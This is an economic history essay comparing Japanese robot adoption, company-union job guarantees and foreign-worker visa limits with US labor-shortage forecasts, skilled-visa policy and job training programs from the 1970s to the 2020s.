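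Japanese robot production began to climb steeply only in 1976. By then the oil crisis had ended the boom, and unemployment had risen from 1.1 percent in 1969 to about 2 percent. Production climbed because the labor shortage had raised wages and they stayed high. According to a study of Japanese industrial policy by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the yearly cost of a worker tripled from 990,000 yen to 3 million yen between 1970 and 1978. Over the same period, the average price of a playback robot, which repeats movements from memory, fell from 12 million yen to 11 million.

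The effect on a factory's calculations was large. At one Japanese car maker, each robot did the work of 1.4 people over two shifts, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1984). If a playback robot replaced that many workers, and one ignores installation and running costs, it paid for itself in

12,000,000 / (1.4 × 990,000) ≈ 8.7 years

in 1970, and in

11,000,000 / (1.4 × 3,000,000) ≈ 2.6 years

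in 1978. General inflation accounts for some of the rise in wages, but robot prices hardly moved during that inflation.

The robot industry developed with almost no state help until the late 1970s. The government then focused its aid on small and medium-sized firms, which had the most trouble attracting workers and could least afford robots. In April 1980 it backed a leasing company owned by 24 robot makers and 10 insurers. A state bank supplied about 60 percent of the company's operating funds in low-interest loans. The government also budgeted 5.8 billion yen in 1980 for cheap loans to small firms that put robots into dirty or dangerous work. Any manufacturer that bought a computerized robot could write off an extra 13 percent of the price in the first year.

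The leasing company signed 52 leases worth 1.1 billion yen in its first full year, twice what it had expected. But Japanese robot makers shipped robots worth 78 billion yen in 1980, so the leases came to about 1.5 percent of the market. Even if firms had also borrowed the whole loan budget, the two programs together would have financed less than a tenth of the robots. Industry representatives told GAO that robots would have spread without government assistance. Japan's lead was also smaller than it looked, because its industry association counted simple manipulators that most other countries left out.

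### The bargain with company unions

In March 1955, seven months before the automation hearings in Washington, Japanese business leaders founded the Japan Productivity Center with government support. In *The Productivity Movement in Japan* (2014), Taniguchi, a later president of the center, lists its three guiding principles: job security and the expansion of employment, joint consultation between labor and management, and a fair distribution of productivity gains. Ebisuno traces the industrial relations of the boom years to these principles.

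The principles were not binding. The largest union federation refused to take part in the movement, and in 1959 the Mitsui company dismissed more than 1,200 coal miners at Miike, whose union lost the long strike that followed. The principles worked better in manufacturing, where output was growing and companies needed workers.

Japanese unions represent the employees of one company, not one trade. A welder at a large firm whose task went to a robot stayed on the payroll and moved to other work. Pay depended mostly on seniority, so the move had little effect on the welder's pay. Workers also received bonuses that rose with profits. American contracts usually tied pay and seniority rights to a particular job, so an American welder had more to lose when a robot took over the task.

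The car maker in the Bureau of Labor Statistics report had 730 robots. Each did the work of 1.4 people, so together they did the work of 1,022, or 1.8 percent of the company's employees. The number of workers in the body shop fell by 4 percent, but about as many retired, so few people had to move. Many Japanese companies at the time still required employees to retire at 55 or a few years later, so workers left steadily. The company moved about 100 workers to new lines that used robots, and sent maintenance and production workers to the robot makers for training.

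Nissan and its union put such practices in writing on March 1, 1983. Under the agreement, described by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1987), Nissan had to consult the union before introducing new technology, could not lay off or downgrade members because of it, and had to retrain them. Kaiser Steel had made a similar promise in 1963. Other Japanese unions wanted more. The federation Domei sought compulsory consultation from the planning stage and special protection for women and older workers. The electrical workers' federation told its unions to oppose new systems that would lead directly to staff cuts.

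Like the American promises, Nissan's covered new technology but not falling sales. The company has since handled plant closures largely through transfers. In 1993 it was relocating workers from its Zama plant, according to the Japan Institute of Labour's *Japan Labor Bulletin* (1993), which also covered small firms' lack of workers in the same issue. Nissan will end production at its Oppama plant near Tokyo in March 2028 and plans to transfer most of the 2,400 production workers to its subsidiary in Kyushu, hundreds of miles away. According to Adnkronos' *Nissan to Set Up Panel with Union over Plant Shutdown*, it is unclear how many will go, but nearby companies that are short of workers are offering to hire them. The tight labor market will probably help workers who stay more than the transfer offer will.

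### Who was outside the guarantee

The promise of no layoffs applied to regular employees of large companies. A parts supplier's workers had their own union, if they had one. Nomura's *Organization and Activities of the Japanese Enterprise Union* describes the national auto workers' body as a confederation of confederations, in which Toyota's union belongs to a federation of Toyota-group unions. Each company union bargained with its own employer, so a supplier's employees could lose work when Toyota changed its methods and have no agreement with Toyota to invoke.

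Companies also changed who did the work. In depressed industries such as shipbuilding, employers offered severance pay to workers who left voluntarily, and more than 10,000 left Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in the years after the first oil crisis. Koshiro (1984), in *Foreign Labor*, reports that employers filled vacancies with part-time workers, who cost less. Without dismissing anyone, companies replaced secure jobs with insecure ones. By the 2020s more than a third of Japanese employees worked part-time, on temporary contracts or through agencies.

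These workers absorbed much of the slump that began in 2008. Nissan ended several agency workers' contracts in March 2009 and then refused to negotiate with them, saying it was not their employer. A labor relations commission later ruled that it had to negotiate, according to Japan Press Weekly (2018), a Communist Party publication. Brazilians and Peruvians of Japanese descent, who had come in the 1990s to do factory work, fared worse. *Keeping the Door Closed* (Burgess, 2020) reports that almost half of them went home and that the government encouraged them to leave with a repatriation scheme. These people lost their jobs because of a recession, not robots, but large companies could promise security to their regular employees partly because they had other workers to let go.

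### What robots did to employment

*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) is the main study of Japan and covers 1978 to 2017. A growing industry buys more robots and hires more people, so simply comparing industries with many and few robots would be misleading. The three economists instead tested whether employment grew faster in industries whose kinds of robot had become cheaper. For example, when welding robots became cheaper relative to assembly robots, car makers, who weld a lot, benefited more than makers of electrical machinery.

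Cheaper robots led industries to install more of them and also to employ more people, because costs fell and output grew. The American technology policy institute ITIF (2021) cites an earlier version of the study, which found that a 1 percent increase in robots due to lower prices went with a 0.28 percent increase in employment. Local labor markets showed the same pattern.

The result does not mean that robots created jobs for Japan as a whole, because an industry that expands when unemployment is 2 percent has to hire many of its workers from other employers. Using a different method, Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) had earlier found no clear relation between robots and total employment in a region, though the relation was positive for manufacturing.

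The best-known American study, *Robots and Jobs* (2020), found the opposite. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared 722 local labor markets between 1990 and 2007 and found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 percent. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) also found that employment fell where robots spread, and that the drop among people aged 55 to 64 was more than twice the average. Both results are common in the wider research. In *Technology and jobs* (2022), a review of the research, 36 percent of the robot studies supported a net gain in employment and 21 percent a net loss, while many of the others found little effect.

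Nursing homes are a better test of the shortage argument because they have struggled to find staff for years. Most Japanese prefectures subsidize robots for them, typically paying half the cost, up to 100,000 yen, according to the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021). The robots help staff lift residents, help residents move about, or monitor them at night. In *Robots and labor in the service sector* (2026), Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues used regional differences in the subsidies to separate the effect of robots from other differences between homes. Homes that adopted robots had less trouble keeping staff and employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. A 2021 version of the study also found that regular nurses earned less per month, possibly because they worked fewer night shifts.

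The method assumes that prefectures did not set their subsidies according to how badly their nursing homes needed staff. But a separate comparison that followed individual homes over time supports the same conclusion. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, found higher employment and retention in homes with robots, especially among non-regular care workers. Residents in those homes also had fewer restraints and pressure ulcers. In a summary of the research, Lee and colleagues report that homes with mobility robots had more falls.

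The shortage argument holds up fairly well in Japanese nursing homes, but the shortage is partly a result of policy. Nursing homes get most of their income from fees that the government sets, and those fees limit wages, which are well below the Japanese average. The government could make the jobs easier to fill by raising the fees, but taxpayers and people who pay insurance premiums would bear the cost.

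### Scarcity, job guarantees or exports

Three explanations could account for the difference between Japan and the United States: scarce workers, secure jobs and growing sales.

Labor scarcity does help explain which countries buy robots. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the growth of robots in dozens of countries with the growth in the number of workers over 55 relative to younger ones. Ageing accounted for about 35 percent of the differences between countries, and Japan, Germany and South Korea were among the countries that aged fast and installed many robots. Birth rates from decades earlier, which robots cannot have caused, predicted the same pattern. Middle-aged people do most of the manual work in factories, so an ageing country runs short of them first. But Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that in ageing countries labor's share of income fell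 most in the industries that were easiest to automate.

A labor shortage is also a weak explanation for Japan's employment gains, because Japan had one for only part of the period that Adachi and colleagues studied. Unemployment reached 5.4 percent in 2002, and job applicants outnumbered openings for most of the two decades after 1992. Japanese factories had about 390,000 robots in 2000 and about 300,000 in 2010. That decline fits the idea that plentiful workers discourage automation, but Japanese companies were also moving factories to China and Southeast Asia.

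Job guarantees can determine who bears a loss, but they cannot make an industry hire. Germany exports heavily, and its works councils protect existing employees. A 2021 study by the economist Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that each robot there was associated with about two fewer manufacturing jobs, offset by new service jobs. Factories kept their existing workers and hired fewer young people. Job guarantees were not the main reason for the Japanese result, because they could at best have held employment steady in industries with many robots, and it grew.

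Sales growth, much of it from exports, seems the best explanation for why robots had little noticeable effect on jobs in Japan. Car and electrical firms bought about two-thirds of the country's robots in 1980. Japanese car makers built 5.3 million vehicles in 1970 and 11 million in 1980, while their exports rose from 1.1 million to 6 million, about 85 percent of the increase in output. A company that doubles its output can absorb robots that replace 1.8 percent of its workforce with little noticeable effect on jobs. RIETI, a government research institute, points out that Japan also made its own robots, so it had the jobs of building them.

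Some of those sales came at the expense of car makers elsewhere. American auto employment fell sharply between 1978 and 1982, as recession and expensive gasoline hurt sales and buyers turned to small Japanese cars. In 1981 Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year. A study of Japan alone includes the jobs that robots helped create in Toyota City but not any that were lost in Detroit. Other countries cannot all copy Japan, because they cannot all win sales from one another.

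### Immigrants after all

Workers became scarce again in the late 1980s. Japan by then had far more robots than any other country, yet it began to employ foreigners in large numbers. Kuwahara, in *Migrant Workers in the Post-War History of Japan*, describes construction firms and small factories that could not attract young Japanese to jobs they considered hard, dirty and dangerous. Some of these jobs paid badly, but others stayed empty despite generous wages. Workers from Pakistan, Bangladesh and Iran entered as tourists and took many of these jobs.

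The government still officially refused to admit unskilled workers, but it opened what scholars call side doors: a visa for foreigners of Japanese descent in 1990 and, soon afterward, a trainee program that in practice supplied cheap labor. The labor ministry estimated that the number of foreign workers, not counting permanent residents, rose from 260,000 in 1990 to 800,000 in 2003, although Japan was in a slump for most of that time. Chiavacci notes that the labor market was less tight in the late 1980s than in the early 1970s, when almost no foreigners had come. More came in the late 1980s because by then many Asians knew about Japanese wages and had a way to get to Japan.

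In December 2018 parliament created a visa for blue-collar workers in industries with labor shortages. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe insisted that it was not an immigration policy. The government expected to admit up to 345,150 people in the first five years, according to Dheeranantakul (2022), but nine months into the program only 1,621 had the visa. By the end of March 2026, 404,527 people had it, according to the Ministry of Justice's *特定技能１号の受入れ見込数及び在留者数について* (2026). Restaurants had reached 95 percent of their limit on these workers, and at the previous year's pace would have hit it within two months.

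The cabinet set new limits on January 23, 2026. The rules, which Japan's Ministry of Justice's *分野別運用方針の主要な記載事項* summarizes, put machines and Japanese workers first. An industry qualifies only if it would still be seriously short of workers after raising productivity and recruiting at home. For each one, officials start with the number of workers it will need and work out the remaining gap:

workers needed − productivity gains − extra hiring at home − current workforce.

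Foreign workers may fill no more than this gap. The limits total 1,231,900 people through March 2029. Of these, 805,700 would hold the skilled worker visa, slightly below the 2024 limit, and 426,200 would come through a program that replaces the trainee scheme in April 2027.

The largest limit on foreign workers, 319,200, is for industrial manufacturing. Food and beverage manufacturing has another 194,900, and together they make up 42 percent of the total. Construction has 199,500 and care 160,700. Even after sixty years of industrial robots, the government thinks factories will need more foreign workers than construction or care will, and its estimates already subtract the productivity gains it expects.

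Small manufacturers are a large part of the reason, as they were in 1980. In 2025 the economy ministry backed a new group to spread robots among small rural firms. *Japanese Group to Help Rural SMEs Adopt Robots amid Labor Shortages* (Adnkronos, 2025) describes one of the group's examples, a metal-pressing company in Kanazawa that could not run at full capacity for lack of workers until it bought two robots to load and unload parts. A firm that makes short runs of many different parts gets less use out of a robot than a car plant does, and may not employ anyone who can program one.

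The formula does not include wages. Employers must pay foreign workers at least as much as Japanese workers in the same job, but this rule, like the bracero program's prevailing wage, does not raise pay that is too low to attract local applicants.

Japan had 2,571,037 foreign workers in 2025, up 11.7 percent in a year, the Thai newspaper The Nation reported in *Japan's foreign workforce surpasses 2.5 million for the first time* (2026). They made up nearly 4 percent of everyone employed in Japan, still far below the foreign share in West Germany in 1973. The number of foreign residents rose from 2.1 million in 2014 (Foreign Press Center Japan, 2025) to 4.1 million at the end of 2025 (City of Yokohama, 2026). Robots delayed Japan's need for immigrants and may have reduced the number it needed, but they did not end that need.

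The government now makes the shortage argument for AI as well. In May 2025 parliament passed a law to promote AI, which calls for a national plan and sets no penalties for companies. The first plan, which the cabinet adopted that December, presents AI as a way to cope with a shrinking population and too few workers, and it favors "physical AI," meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. The economy ministry projected in 2025 that by 2040 Japan would have a surplus of about two million clerical workers and a shortage of about three million people able to work with AI and robots. None of the 19 industries open to foreign skilled workers is office work, so Japan could go on admitting foreigners to fill shortages in other work while its own clerks look for jobs.

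## Predicted shortages, skilled visas and training programs in the United States, 1978 to 2022

Debates over visas and job training in the United States have drawn on forecasts by academics, think tanks and federal agencies. The country has no formula like Japan's for deciding how many foreign workers its industries need. Several of the forecasts predicted shortages that did not occur. In the same decades, computers, robots and imports put millions of Americans out of work.

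### Smaller generations and young men's pay

The economist Richard Easterlin explained the postwar baby boom by a shortage of young workers. Few Americans had been born during the Depression, so those who reached working age in the 1950s faced little competition, earned well, married early and had many children. Their children crowded into the labor market in the 1970s, and young men's pay fell. In his 1978 presidential address to the Population Association of America, Easterlin predicted that pay would start to rise by 1984, when a smaller generation started work. He also expected more marriages, another baby boom, less crime and higher test scores.

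Easterlin compared the number of men aged 15 to 29 with the number aged 30 to 64. That ratio fell, as he expected, but according to *The pig in the python* (Ruggles 2026), young men's pay also fell for most of the next three decades, apart from a rise in the 1990s boom. Men aged 25 to 29 who worked full-time earned 25 percent less in 2015 than in 1973, after inflation.

Ruggles traces the error to the people Easterlin left out. Easterlin ignored women because he thought they did different jobs from men, and he did not expect many immigrants to compete with Americans. But the labor force grew by almost 25 million in the 1970s, and about half of that growth came from women's rising employment. After 1980 young immigrants made up for part of the drop in young Americans. The people who had started work in the 1970s also kept their jobs for decades. To capture this, Ruggles measures competition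 for jobs as

(labor force now − labor force 50 years ago) / population aged 18 to 64.

This index stayed high until 2015, the year young men's pay reached its lowest point. The match is limited evidence because Ruggles built the index after the fact and has only about one observation per decade. Ruggles acknowledges that unions were also shrinking and imports rising while pay fell. Ruggles now projects a shortage of young workers by 2040.

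No law was based on Easterlin's forecast, but it was comforting to anyone worried about young men's pay because it implied that the problem would go away without legislation.

### Workforce 2000

The Labor Department commissioned the next forecast itself. According to Kurlander, Labor Secretary William Brock had an assistant secretary, Roger Semerad, order it from the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Indianapolis. *Workforce 2000* (Johnston and Packer 1987) predicted that the labor force would grow by only 1 percent a year in the 1990s, more slowly than at any time since the 1930s, and that the number of workers aged 16 to 24 would fall by almost 2 million. The report also rated jobs by the mathematics, language and reasoning they required, and placed 41 percent of new jobs in the top three of six skill groups, compared with 24 percent of existing jobs.

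Johnston and Packer's main scenario had unemployment at just over 7 percent in 2000, though people remember their work as a forecast of labor shortage. They expected employers to compete for educated workers while people with little schooling went without jobs, much as Charles Killingsworth had argued in 1963. They also expected manufacturing to lose about 2 million jobs to rising productivity, and thought employers short of young workers might buy labor-saving machines.

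Labor Department officials emphasized the shortage more. Elizabeth Dole, the second labor secretary after Brock, warned of "a workforce crisis," and in November 1990 an assistant secretary wrote that businesses would face a severe shortage of qualified workers. Mishel and Teixeira (1991), in *The Myth of the Coming Labor Shortage*, collected these statements and argued against them.

They began with the best-known number in the Hudson report. Its summary said that native-born white men would make up only 15 percent of "new entrants" to the labor force, compared with 47 percent of the labor force in 1985. But Johnston and Packer had counted net additions, meaning the people who join minus the people who leave. If an economy has 100 workers, and 20 join while 10 retire, it has 20 entrants but a net addition of only 10. White men were the largest group of retirees, so most young white men replaced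 someone and did not show up in the net figure. Using government projections for 1988 to 2000, Mishel and Teixeira found that non-Hispanic white men would account for 12 percent of net growth but 32 percent of entrants. On Johnston and Packer's own numbers, in millions of workers, native-born white men would still be

(0.47 × 115.5 + 0.15 × 25.0) / 140.5 ≈ 41 percent

of the labor force in 2000. An employer who read that only 15 percent of recruits would be white men could easily conclude that the usual applicants were about to disappear.

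Their second objection was that a fast-growing occupation can add little to the average skill requirement if it starts small. In one of their examples, an occupation doubles from 10 million to 20 million workers while total employment grows by half, so its share of all jobs rises only from 10 to 13.3 percent. After accounting for this, they projected that changes in the mix of occupations would raise skill requirements in the 1990s only a third to a quarter as fast as between 1973 and 1986.

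They also applied the pay test and found that young men with a high school diploma and less than five years' experience earned 18 percent less in 1987 than in 1979. That is strong evidence against a general shortage, though Johnston and Packer had not predicted a shortage of workers without a degree.

In 2000 the labor force was about 142.6 million, close to the 140.5 million that Johnston and Packer had forecast, but unemployment was 4 percent. They had underestimated demand, the opposite of Ralph Cordiner's mistake in 1955. Mishel and Teixeira expected pay to stagnate through the 1990s. It did until about 1995, then rose at all levels. They also expected a surplus of college graduates, but graduates' pay kept growing faster than everyone else's, so Johnston and Packer's forecast was better on that point.

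### A shortfall of scientists

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, made a simpler forecast with a worse result. In 1984 the White House science office asked it to study the supply of scientists and engineers. *NSF Review* (Wells 1992), GAO's testimony to Congress, describes the resulting April 1987 study, in which the foundation's staff projected a shortfall of 692,000 bachelor's degrees in natural science and engineering between 1985 and 2010. Later versions put the figure at 675,000, or about 27,000 a year.

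The analysts assumed the country would need as many degrees every year as it awarded at the mid-1980s peak. They then projected how many degrees would be awarded by multiplying the falling number of 22-year-olds by the share who usually earned them, and called the difference between the two figures a "shortfall." They did not estimate how many scientists employers would hire or at what pay, so lower demand would not have changed the result.

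Erich Bloch, the foundation's director, often repeated the number. Mervis reported in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage* that people used it to argue for more federal spending on science education and research. The foundation would distribute much of that money. When asked who had reviewed the study, foundation officials named nine people. According to Wells, eight of them said they had given no formal review, and the ninth could not remember.

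Howard Wolpe, a Michigan Democrat, held a hearing on the forecast on April 8, 1992. The House Subcommittee on Science, Space, and Technology's hearing record, *Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s* (1992), includes critical reviews of a 1989 draft written by other staff of the foundation. Peter House, the study's director, had rejected these reviews. The record also includes messages from the winter of 1990–91 in which staff tried to find out whether their leaders had used the word "shortfall" before Congress.

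By then the Cold War was over and defense companies were laying off engineers. Kevin Aylesworth, a physicist who had founded the Young Scientists' Network, testified and gave the subcommittee press clippings, including a story about young physicists who could find few jobs. West (1994) reported that the experts at the hearing said the shortage "has never materialized" and that many fields had a surplus. Some engineers had reason to resent the forecast, because they had chosen their degrees while officials were repeating it.

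### The Immigration Act of 1990 and the H-1B visa

Johnston and Packer had recommended gradually raising immigration quotas, because the country would need more educated immigrants as its labor force grew more slowly. In October 1990 the House debated a bill whose stated purposes included meeting "identified labor shortages." According to the Congressional Record (1990), Bruce Morrison of Connecticut told members that factories were closing or moving abroad because they could not find skilled Americans. Hamilton Fish of New York said that American business had not previously taken an interest in the bill.

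The forecasts did not create the bill, which Fish traced to a commission that had reported in 1981. Its main supporters spoke first about reuniting families. The shortage argument mainly helped the part about skilled workers. Eisner, in *US Immigration Law Both Helps and Hinders Foreign Researchers*, reported that the law tripled permanent visas for skilled workers to 140,000 a year, a total that also covers their spouses and children. The law changed the overall mix of immigrants only modestly. According to the Migration Policy Institute's *The Immigration Act of 1990*, immigrants chosen for their skills rose from 9 percent of permanent admissions in 1990 to 15 percent in 2014.

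Congress considered testing claims of shortage. *101st Congress > House > Vote 873*, Voteview's summary of the bill, describes a pilot program in which the Secretary of Labor would determine whether up to ten occupations had a shortage or a surplus of workers. In occupations with a shortage, employers would no longer have to show, case by case, that they could not find American workers.

Nothing like this applied to the new temporary visa, the H-1B, for jobs that normally require a degree. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, wanted employers to try to recruit Americans first and wanted the Labor Department to enforce wage rules. Business groups objected to the paperwork. According to Brewminate, a history website, Congress dropped the recruitment rule but set a minimum wage for visa holders and a limit of 65,000 visas a year. The limit was a real concession to the unions,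 because the visa that the H-1B replaced had none, according to Datamation's *Enlarging and Enriching the U.S. Labor Pool*. But most employers could now hire a foreign engineer without showing a shortage, whereas even the bracero program had required the government to certify one.

The House committee that wrote the bill expected the extra permanent visas to reduce employers' reliance on temporary workers, according to the Center for Immigration Studies' *Tonight's '60 Minutes' Segment on H-1B*. Instead, employers came to rely on temporary workers more. In 1996, Sun Microsystems, Intel, Microsoft and the National Association of Manufacturers persuaded Congress to drop proposed limits on skilled foreign workers. The demographer Michael Teitelbaum objected that the country had a surplus of engineers, and his *Too Many Engineers, Too Few Jobs* traced claims of a shortage back to Bloch's figure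 of 675,000.

Congress raised the limit to 115,000 in 1998. It also required companies with a large share of H-1B workers to recruit Americans first and not to replace them, but these rules did not cover visa holders who earned at least $60,000 or had a master's degree. In October 2000 it raised the limit again, to 195,000 for three years, and separate legislation doubled the employer's fee to $1,000. The law exempted universities and nonprofit research organizations from the limit and set aside part of the fees to train Americans in information technology skills that were in short supply (Congressional Research Service, 2001).

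The technology boom was already ending. Companies used fewer than 80,000 of the 195,000 visas in both fiscal 2002 and 2003, and the limit returned to 65,000 in 2004, with 20,000 more soon added for people with advanced American degrees. Employers' demand for foreign engineers had limits, but they still brought in tens of thousands a year while American programmers were losing their jobs. IEEE-USA, which represents American electrical engineers, has argued for permanent visas instead of temporary ones, because permanent residents can easily change employers.

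### Training for the jobs employers described

In October 1982, with unemployment above 10 percent, President Reagan signed the Job Training Partnership Act. The act ended the public jobs funded by the 1973 law and most allowances for trainees, and it put local councils with business majorities in charge of choosing which skills to teach. A separate program served displaced workers, but GAO estimated in 1987 that it reached no more than about 7 percent of them.

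The shortage forecasts helped displaced workers, at least on paper, because a country expecting to run short of skilled workers had reason to keep experienced ones employed. In his foreword to the Hudson report, Semerad wrote that the Labor Department was rethinking its programs in light of the forecast and had proposed new legislation on worker readjustment. In 1988 Congress expanded the program for displaced workers and required large employers to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs.

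The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 replaced the 1982 law when unemployment was 4.5 percent. It opened job centers to everyone and gave some people vouchers for courses that led to occupations in demand. The Hudson report had suggested a related idea, tax-favored training accounts in which workers would save their own money.

The program soon faced more displaced workers than it could handle. Manufacturing employment fell from 17.3 million in 2000 to 11.5 million in 2010. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that Chinese imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs outside manufacturing. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that robots had eliminated about 400,000 jobs by 2007. Computers also took over much of the routine work of clerks and typists. Apart from a one-time increase in 2009, Congress let the training budget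 shrink in inflation-adjusted terms.

### The skills gap after 2008

Unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009, but many employers said they could not find qualified people. In a 2011 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute, manufacturers reported that 5 percent of their jobs were unfilled for lack of qualified candidates. Deloitte extrapolated this to 600,000 jobs. The federal government, which had surveyed vacancies nationally since 2000, counted fewer than 300,000 openings in all of manufacturing.

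The claim also entered debates over monetary policy. Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, argued in 2010 that much unemployment came from a mismatch between workers and jobs, which the Federal Reserve could do little about. He changed his mind in 2012. His original argument resembled Killingsworth's case against the 1964 tax cut, but this time there were data to test it. Ayşegül Şahin and colleagues compared vacancies with job seekers across industries and occupations and concluded in 2014 that mismatch explained at most about a third of the rise in unemployment.

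Peter Cappelli, who studies management at the University of Pennsylvania, blamed employers in *Why Good People Can't Get Jobs* (2012). He argued that companies had cut their own training and wanted people who had already done the same job elsewhere. They listed so many requirements that their screening software rejected nearly everyone, and some offered too little pay. Cappelli tells of a company whose software rejected all 25,000 applications for an ordinary engineering job, though a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

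Alicia Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance had better evidence, from tens of millions of online job advertisements. In *Downskilling* (2016), they found that when a local unemployment rate fell by one percentage point, the share of advertisements asking for a college degree fell by about 0.27 percentage points. In a companion paper, they showed that employers had raised their requirements when workers were plentiful, including where soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan added to the supply. Employers who raise requirements because they have many applicants, then complain that few meet them, have created part of the gap themselves.

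The effect was small, however. Between 2010 and 2014 national unemployment fell by 3.4 points. If the local estimate holds for the whole country, that would lower the share of jobs requiring a degree by only about

3.4 × 0.27 ≈ 0.9 percentage points.

Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found in 2018 that requirements rose most in the cities the recession hit hardest, and were still higher at the end of 2015. Companies there had also invested more in equipment, and the change was largest in routine occupations. This suggests that part of the increase was permanent because employers had used the slump, when workers were plentiful, to replace routine workers with machines and a few better-educated people.

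Congress responded to the skills gap with the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, which passed the Senate by 95 to 3 and the House by 415 to 6 in the summer of 2014. The act required states to plan training around "in-demand" industries and paid up to 75 percent of some trainees' wages while they learned on the job. It also allowed local boards, with the governor's approval, to move all their money for displaced workers into the general program for adults. Between 2011 and 2014, community colleges received nearly $2 billion in grants that Congress had created under the trade assistance law, largely to design courses with local employers. The courses were open to anyone, including displaced workers.

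### What the programs did for the people in them

The 1982 law led to the first large randomized test of federal training. Researchers assigned about 20,000 applicants at 16 sites either to the program or to a group that could not enroll for 18 months. Women who enrolled earned about $1,800 more over 30 months than they otherwise would have, and men about $1,600 more. Young people gained nothing. The gains were worth more than the program cost, but they were too small to lift many people out of poverty or to replace a lost factory wage.

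A similar test of the 1998 law, reported in 2017, found that help from a counselor raised earnings, but that adding access to funded training did not raise them further within 30 months. Many people in the comparison groups had found training elsewhere, so the test provides little evidence about people who would otherwise have had none. A 2013 study by Fredrik Andersson, Harry Holzer and colleagues matched trainees with similar people who did not train, and found modest gains for disadvantaged adults but little or none for displaced workers.

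Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving workers who lost their jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s still earned about 25 percent less several years later. In a later study of displaced workers in Washington State, a year of community college raised long-run earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. Technical and mathematical courses raised earnings much more than other courses. Retraining can therefore help displaced workers, but even a full year makes up for less than half of a typical loss.

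The strongest results come from programs that do what business leaders have asked for and train people for jobs that employers in a particular industry, such as health care or information technology, want to fill. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed four randomized trials of such programs in 2022 and found earnings gains of 14 to 39 percent in the year after training. These programs screen applicants carefully, turn many away, and mostly accept poor adults rather than older workers laid off from factories. Still, the results show that training people for vacancies can help them if the vacancies are real and pay well.

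Trade Adjustment Assistance was the main program for displaced workers. Congress created it in 1962 for people who lost their jobs because of imports, though it helped no one until 1969. In its later form it offered training, help with moving, and up to two and a half years of income support, including ordinary unemployment benefits. Workers over 50 who took a lower-paid job could receive half the difference in pay for two years, up to a limit.

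Two evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance reached opposite conclusions. In 2012 researchers at Mathematica found that participants earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year than similar unemployed workers. In 2018 the economist Benjamin Hyman estimated that workers whose petitions were approved earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, although the yearly gain had faded by the end. His estimate relied on the fact that petitions are assigned to government investigators almost at random, and some investigators approve more than others.

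Hyman's method is better at ruling out hidden differences between the groups, and he followed people for longer. Trainees give up earnings while they train, so a four-year study measures most of the cost but little of the benefit. Mathematica's participants also finished their courses around the 2008–2009 recession, when work was hard to find. Hyman and colleagues later found that the payments to workers over 50 got them back to work sooner and nearly paid for themselves.

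### Record vacancies in 2021 and 2022

The shortage after the pandemic was real by the usual test. Employers had a record of about 12 million job openings in March 2022, or about two for every unemployed person. Pay rose fastest in the lowest-paid jobs. Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew estimated in 2023 that these raises undid about a third of the growth since 1980 in the gap between high and low wages.

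Employers and robot makers predicted that the shortage would force companies to automate. White Castle announced in February 2022 that it would put robot fry cooks in 100 restaurants, and trucking companies pointed to a lack of drivers. Robot orders seemed to support the prediction. According to the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade group, North American companies ordered a record 39,708 robots in 2021 and 44,196 in 2022. In 2023 orders fell about 30 percent, to 31,159, though employers still had far more openings than before the pandemic. Car makers and their suppliers, who were building electric vehicle plants, had placed many of the orders during the boom, and interest rates had since risen steeply. The labor shortage may have increased orders, but it was not enough to keep them up.

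Restaurants, which complained the loudest about labor shortages, mostly hired people instead of automating. The chief executive of McDonald's said in July 2022 that robots did not make economic sense in most of its restaurants. By September 2023, restaurants and bars employed as many people as before the pandemic.

Openings fell to about 7.5 million by the end of 2024, while unemployment rose only from 3.6 to about 4 percent. Several economists had thought vacancies could not fall so far without heavy layoffs. Part of the explanation is that quits fell from about 4.5 million a month to a little over 3 million, so employers had fewer jobs to refill. Immigration also rose sharply in 2022 and 2023 and supplied workers to construction, restaurants and other industries that had been short of them.

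### Why Trade Adjustment Assistance lapsed

On July 1, 2022, with unemployment at 3.6 percent, the Labor Department lost its authority to approve new groups of workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance. In the previous full fiscal year it had approved about 107,000 workers. Congress appears to have let the program lapse because of a dispute over trade, not because jobs were plentiful.

Congress had set the 2022 end date for aid to displaced workers seven years earlier. Since the 1970s, many Democrats had accepted trade agreements only in return for this aid, which many Republicans had accepted only to get the agreements. In June 2015 House Democrats voted against the aid, which most of them supported, to block a bill that would speed trade agreements through Congress. Both measures passed later that month. The aid was to shrink in mid-2021, when the president's negotiating authority expired,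 and end a year later.

President Biden did not ask Congress to renew that authority, and Republicans on the House committee in charge of trade would not support the assistance without it. In February 2022 the House passed, on a nearly party-line vote, a large bill on competition with China that would have renewed the assistance. The Senate's version did not include a renewal. When Congress passed part of that legislation as the CHIPS and Science Act in July, it left out the trade provisions.

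The case is stronger because an expanded version of the program had also expired in February 2011, despite 9 percent unemployment. Congress restored most of it that October, in a deal that also approved trade agreements with South Korea, Colombia and Panama. The tight labor market of 2022 probably made the final lapse easier to ignore, and critics could cite the poor results Mathematica found, but the lapse can be explained without either.

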